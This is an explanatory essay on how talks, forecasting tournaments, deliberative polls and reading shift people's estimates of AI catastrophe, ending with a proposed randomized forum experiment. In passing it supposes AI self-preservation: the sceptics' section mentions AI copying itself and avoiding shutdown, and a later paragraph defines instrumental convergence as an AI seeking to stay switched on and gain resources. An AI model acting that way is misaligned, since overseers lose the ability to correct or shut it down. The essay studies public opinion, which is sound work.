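Nate Soares's talk at Harvard in March 2026 was closer to an ordinary person's first serious encounter with the case for alarm. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then took questions for about 35 minutes from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and finally from the audience. Kestin raised counterarguments, such as that AI models trained on human writing may be better able to understand human values. About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 of them.

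The median p(doom) among the 89 people rose from 50% to 70%, but the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. People chose from seven ranges, and 54 chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The median is the answer of the person in the middle, so it jumped 20 points once a few people moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The average is therefore a better guide to how much opinion changed.

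| Had heard about the topic before | People | Moved up | Stayed | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

We would expect this pattern if new arguments change minds. The groups started with similar estimates, so newcomers didn't move more just because they had further to go. The result for experts is less certain. None of the ten moved up, but there was about a one in twelve chance of that even if experts were as likely to move up as people who had heard a great deal.

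Kestin and Soares asked people only after the event how much they had already heard, which weakens the pattern a little. People struck by several new arguments might well decide that they had known very little, while those who were unimpressed might feel that they had heard all the arguments before.

The bigger problems are the audience and the lack of a comparison group. These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their average estimate was already 50% at the start. Soares co-wrote both the book and the study. People who come to hear a case are probably easier to persuade than people who stay at home, even if their answers are sincere. The survey also covered only danger, so it is unclear whether the newcomers left expecting more benefit from AI as well as more harm.

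### Experts and superforecasters

A much longer online debate had much less effect. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, exchanged arguments about threats to humanity, with bonuses for persuasive ones. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active.

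Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought. Nobody will know for decades who was right about 2100, so a bad forecast carries little risk of embarrassment. In support, the paper reports that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run.

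Some participants blamed the format, which was much like a forum. In comments on the announcement, one said they had often changed their mind in conversation but perhaps never in a comment thread. Another remembered waiting more than a week for replies from teammates, who were mostly anonymous usernames, and forgetting their own reasoning in the meantime. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

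In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The institute reported that the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

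The worried group accounted for nearly all of the change in percentage points. Proportionally, both groups' estimates changed by a fifth, and the worried group's estimate was still more than 160 times as high as the sceptics'. The debate may not have caused all of this change. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

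The worried group and the sceptics could summarise each other's arguments well, and both thought AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 (88% and 90%, respectively). Yet they drew very different conclusions about extinction. The worried group started from the idea that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, while the sceptics started from the idea that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of some severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

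The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many steps, but said they would change their estimates if AI showed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The 2026 American focus groups likewise took an incident more seriously than warnings. If other sceptics are similar, events will change their minds more than debate will.

Both groups would also shift their views if their own peers changed their minds. The institute thinks people would mainly take this as a sign that new evidence had emerged, though social comparison would produce the same effect. Either way, someone who has argued about AI for years may respond more to a respected colleague's change of mind than to an opponent's arguments.

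People are similarly stubborn about subjects other than AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had done joint research with their opponents. Asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory.

Later results haven't settled the argument either. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI's progress, the superforecasters more than the specialists. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025; the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening by then, and the specialists 8.6%. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, across all the questions with answers, people's accuracy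 was unrelated to their estimates of long-run risk.

### Deliberative polls

In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a cross-section of the public before and after they discuss an issue in small groups and question experts with competing views. Between 2023 and 2025, Stanford University and Meta held three about AI. The discussions took place by video, and software managed the queue of speakers and prompted quiet people to talk. The table shows the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives, as reported by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026).

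| Year | Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| 2023 | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| 2023 | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| 2023 | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% |
| 2024 | India | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| 2025 | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% |

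Meta's participants, who discussed how chatbots should behave and who should control AI glasses, became more positive every time. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, the shift in 2023 was especially notable among people who had been unfamiliar with AI. Newcomers also moved most at Harvard, but they became more alarmed after Soares argued that AI would kill everyone. Newcomers therefore seem to be open to persuasion in either direction, depending on what they hear. If online forums work in the same way, a newcomer's first few weeks on LessWrong and on r/accelerate would have opposite effects.

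The 2023 discussions also made people more likely to accept some claims about both AI's harms and its benefits. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) found that agreement that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. In Spain, agreement that chatbots save companies time and resources rose by 9.8 points. Biased chatbots and saved time are much smaller matters than the catastrophes and cures of the double-edged view, but these results suggest that balanced discussion can raise people's estimates of harm and benefit at the same time.

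These groups did not polarize either. Views generally moved closer together between people who had used chatbots and people who hadn't. Like-minded people would have been harder to find in these groups than on a specialist forum, and the briefing materials gave arguments for and against each proposal.

The rise in optimism may not be due to argument, though. In the United States, the share of participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 59.5% to 71.3% between the two surveys in 2023. Some participants may have become more optimistic about AI because they had just tried it. Meta, which sells AI products, also chose the countries, and people discussing how to design a product assume that somebody will build it.

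Selection is a problem here too, although Chang and colleagues did more to address it than most. The polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 people from its opt-in panels, and 5,476 said they were interested in taking part. The organisers invited some of these and kept the rest as a control group, so both groups were interested in spending a weekend discussing AI. But only 39% of those invited turned up, whereas 74% of the control group answered the final survey, so the people who attended may still have been unusually open-minded.

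Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes another deliberation with a control group, in which participants became more supportive of using AI in decision-making after learning about specific uses.

Outside events seem to outweigh a weekend of discussion. Before anyone had deliberated, the share of American participants with a positive view was 11.6 points lower in 2025 than in 2023, a larger change than either discussion produced. (The samples were different, and the earlier poll asked about generative AI.)

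### People who only read

At the time of Tan and colleagues' study, r/changemyview had over 211,000 subscribers, but fewer than 87,000 people had written anything in the discussions studied. The study counted only deltas from the original posters, so it can't show whether the majority who wrote nothing changed their minds.

Readers could be easier to persuade than writers because they haven't committed themselves in public and can change their minds without embarrassment. But they could also be harder to persuade, because they don't have to answer objections and can skip anything they dislike. Many people are in this position, since social media was a leading source of information about AI in the Future of Life Institute's survey. Their conclusions will depend partly on how far down the page they read, because a few lines of counterargument were apparently enough to reverse the effect of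 an argument in the AI Impacts experiment.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested whether reading changes the views of people who already know a lot about AI. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly assigned each of them to read one of four texts. Three were warnings, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell and a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was an ordinary news article about AI misuse. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed anything but a very large effect.

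Even so, the result is consistent with the Harvard table, where experts moved least. It is less consistent with another of Field's findings, that the least worried experts were the least familiar with the arguments for worry. Only about a fifth of his sample knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal has reason to stay switched on and gain resources. If unfamiliarity were the main reason for their lack of concern, a good introduction ought to have made them more concerned. A few pages may have been too short to do so, or people who find the danger implausible may never bother to learn the vocabulary, which would be another selection effect.

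### How p(doom) left the forums

The term "p(doom)" has apparently been used on forums since 2009. It had reached X, formerly Twitter, by 2023, when Yann LeCun posted there that his own figure was below 1%. Roman Yampolskiy posted his in 2024. By 2025, Field had used the term in the title of a survey of AI experts.

The question behind the term has also spread, often without the term itself. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, and the median answer was 5%. Kestin and Soares adapted that question for their audience at Harvard, most of whom worked outside universities or had retired. The extinction statement spread in a similar way, from a LessWrong post to a YouGov poll in about two months.

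Some forum material reaches the public very quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 11 March 2024. Within a week, Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) described the same study to a general audience. Books are slower but can give people the whole argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays gave rise to LessWrong, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares in 2025. The Harvard talk was an event for readers, and its hosts included a bookshop and a library.

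Press coverage of forum ideas could matter more than the forums themselves, because it reaches many more people. If a forum raised the p(doom) of 10,000 members by 10 percentage points each, and press coverage raised that of 10 million readers by a tenth of a point each, the coverage would have ten times the total effect, though a change of a tenth of a point would be too small for polls to detect.

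But the spread of a term doesn't prove that belief has spread too. LeCun used the language of p(doom) to reject the idea. The term also became widely known just after ChatGPT did, when many people were forming their first opinions about AI, so timing alone doesn't show that the forums caused the rise in American concern between 2022 and 2023. People also choose what they read, and even at the Harvard event, 82% of the matched audience had already heard at least a moderate amount about the danger.

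### An experiment that could settle it

Randomly assigning people to take part in debates could separate the effect of debate from differences in who chooses to join. The Forecasting Research Institute grouped people by their existing views, and Kestin and Soares surveyed whoever came. Field used random assignment, but only for short texts.

A better experiment would start with people who don't visit forums about AI. Researchers would ask them to rate AI's potential benefits and harms separately, and to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. They would then assign them at random to one of four groups for two months:

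1. regular visits to a forum where most members are alarmed about AI;
2. regular visits to a forum where most members are hopeful;
3. articles that make the same arguments, without votes or replies;
4. nothing.

If forums change minds, visitors to the alarmed and hopeful forums should come to hold different views, whereas their views should end up much the same if forums only attract people who already agree with them. Comparing both groups with people who read articles would show whether votes and replies have any effect beyond that of the arguments. The researchers could also let only a random half of the forum visitors post, to find out whether writing posts affects their views. Everyone would answer the same questions at the end and again three months later. If ratings of both benefit and harm rose, that would indicate a shift towards the double-edged view.

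The analysis would have to include people who were assigned to a forum and never logged in. Leaving them out would bring selection back, since those who stayed would be the ones who liked it there. Including them makes the experiment expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups, researchers need roughly

*n* = 16*s*²/*d*²

people in each, where *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. If *s* is 1 point on a five-point scale and a forum moves its visitors by 0.25 points, about as much as the extinction headlines did, 256 people per group would be enough. If only 40% of those assigned actually visit, roughly the turnout in Meta's 2023 discussions, the average change for the whole group falls to 0.1 points and the number needed rises to 1,600. Four groups would then take 6,400 people, which is fewer than the 10,800 whom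 Hoes and Gilardi recruited to read headlines.
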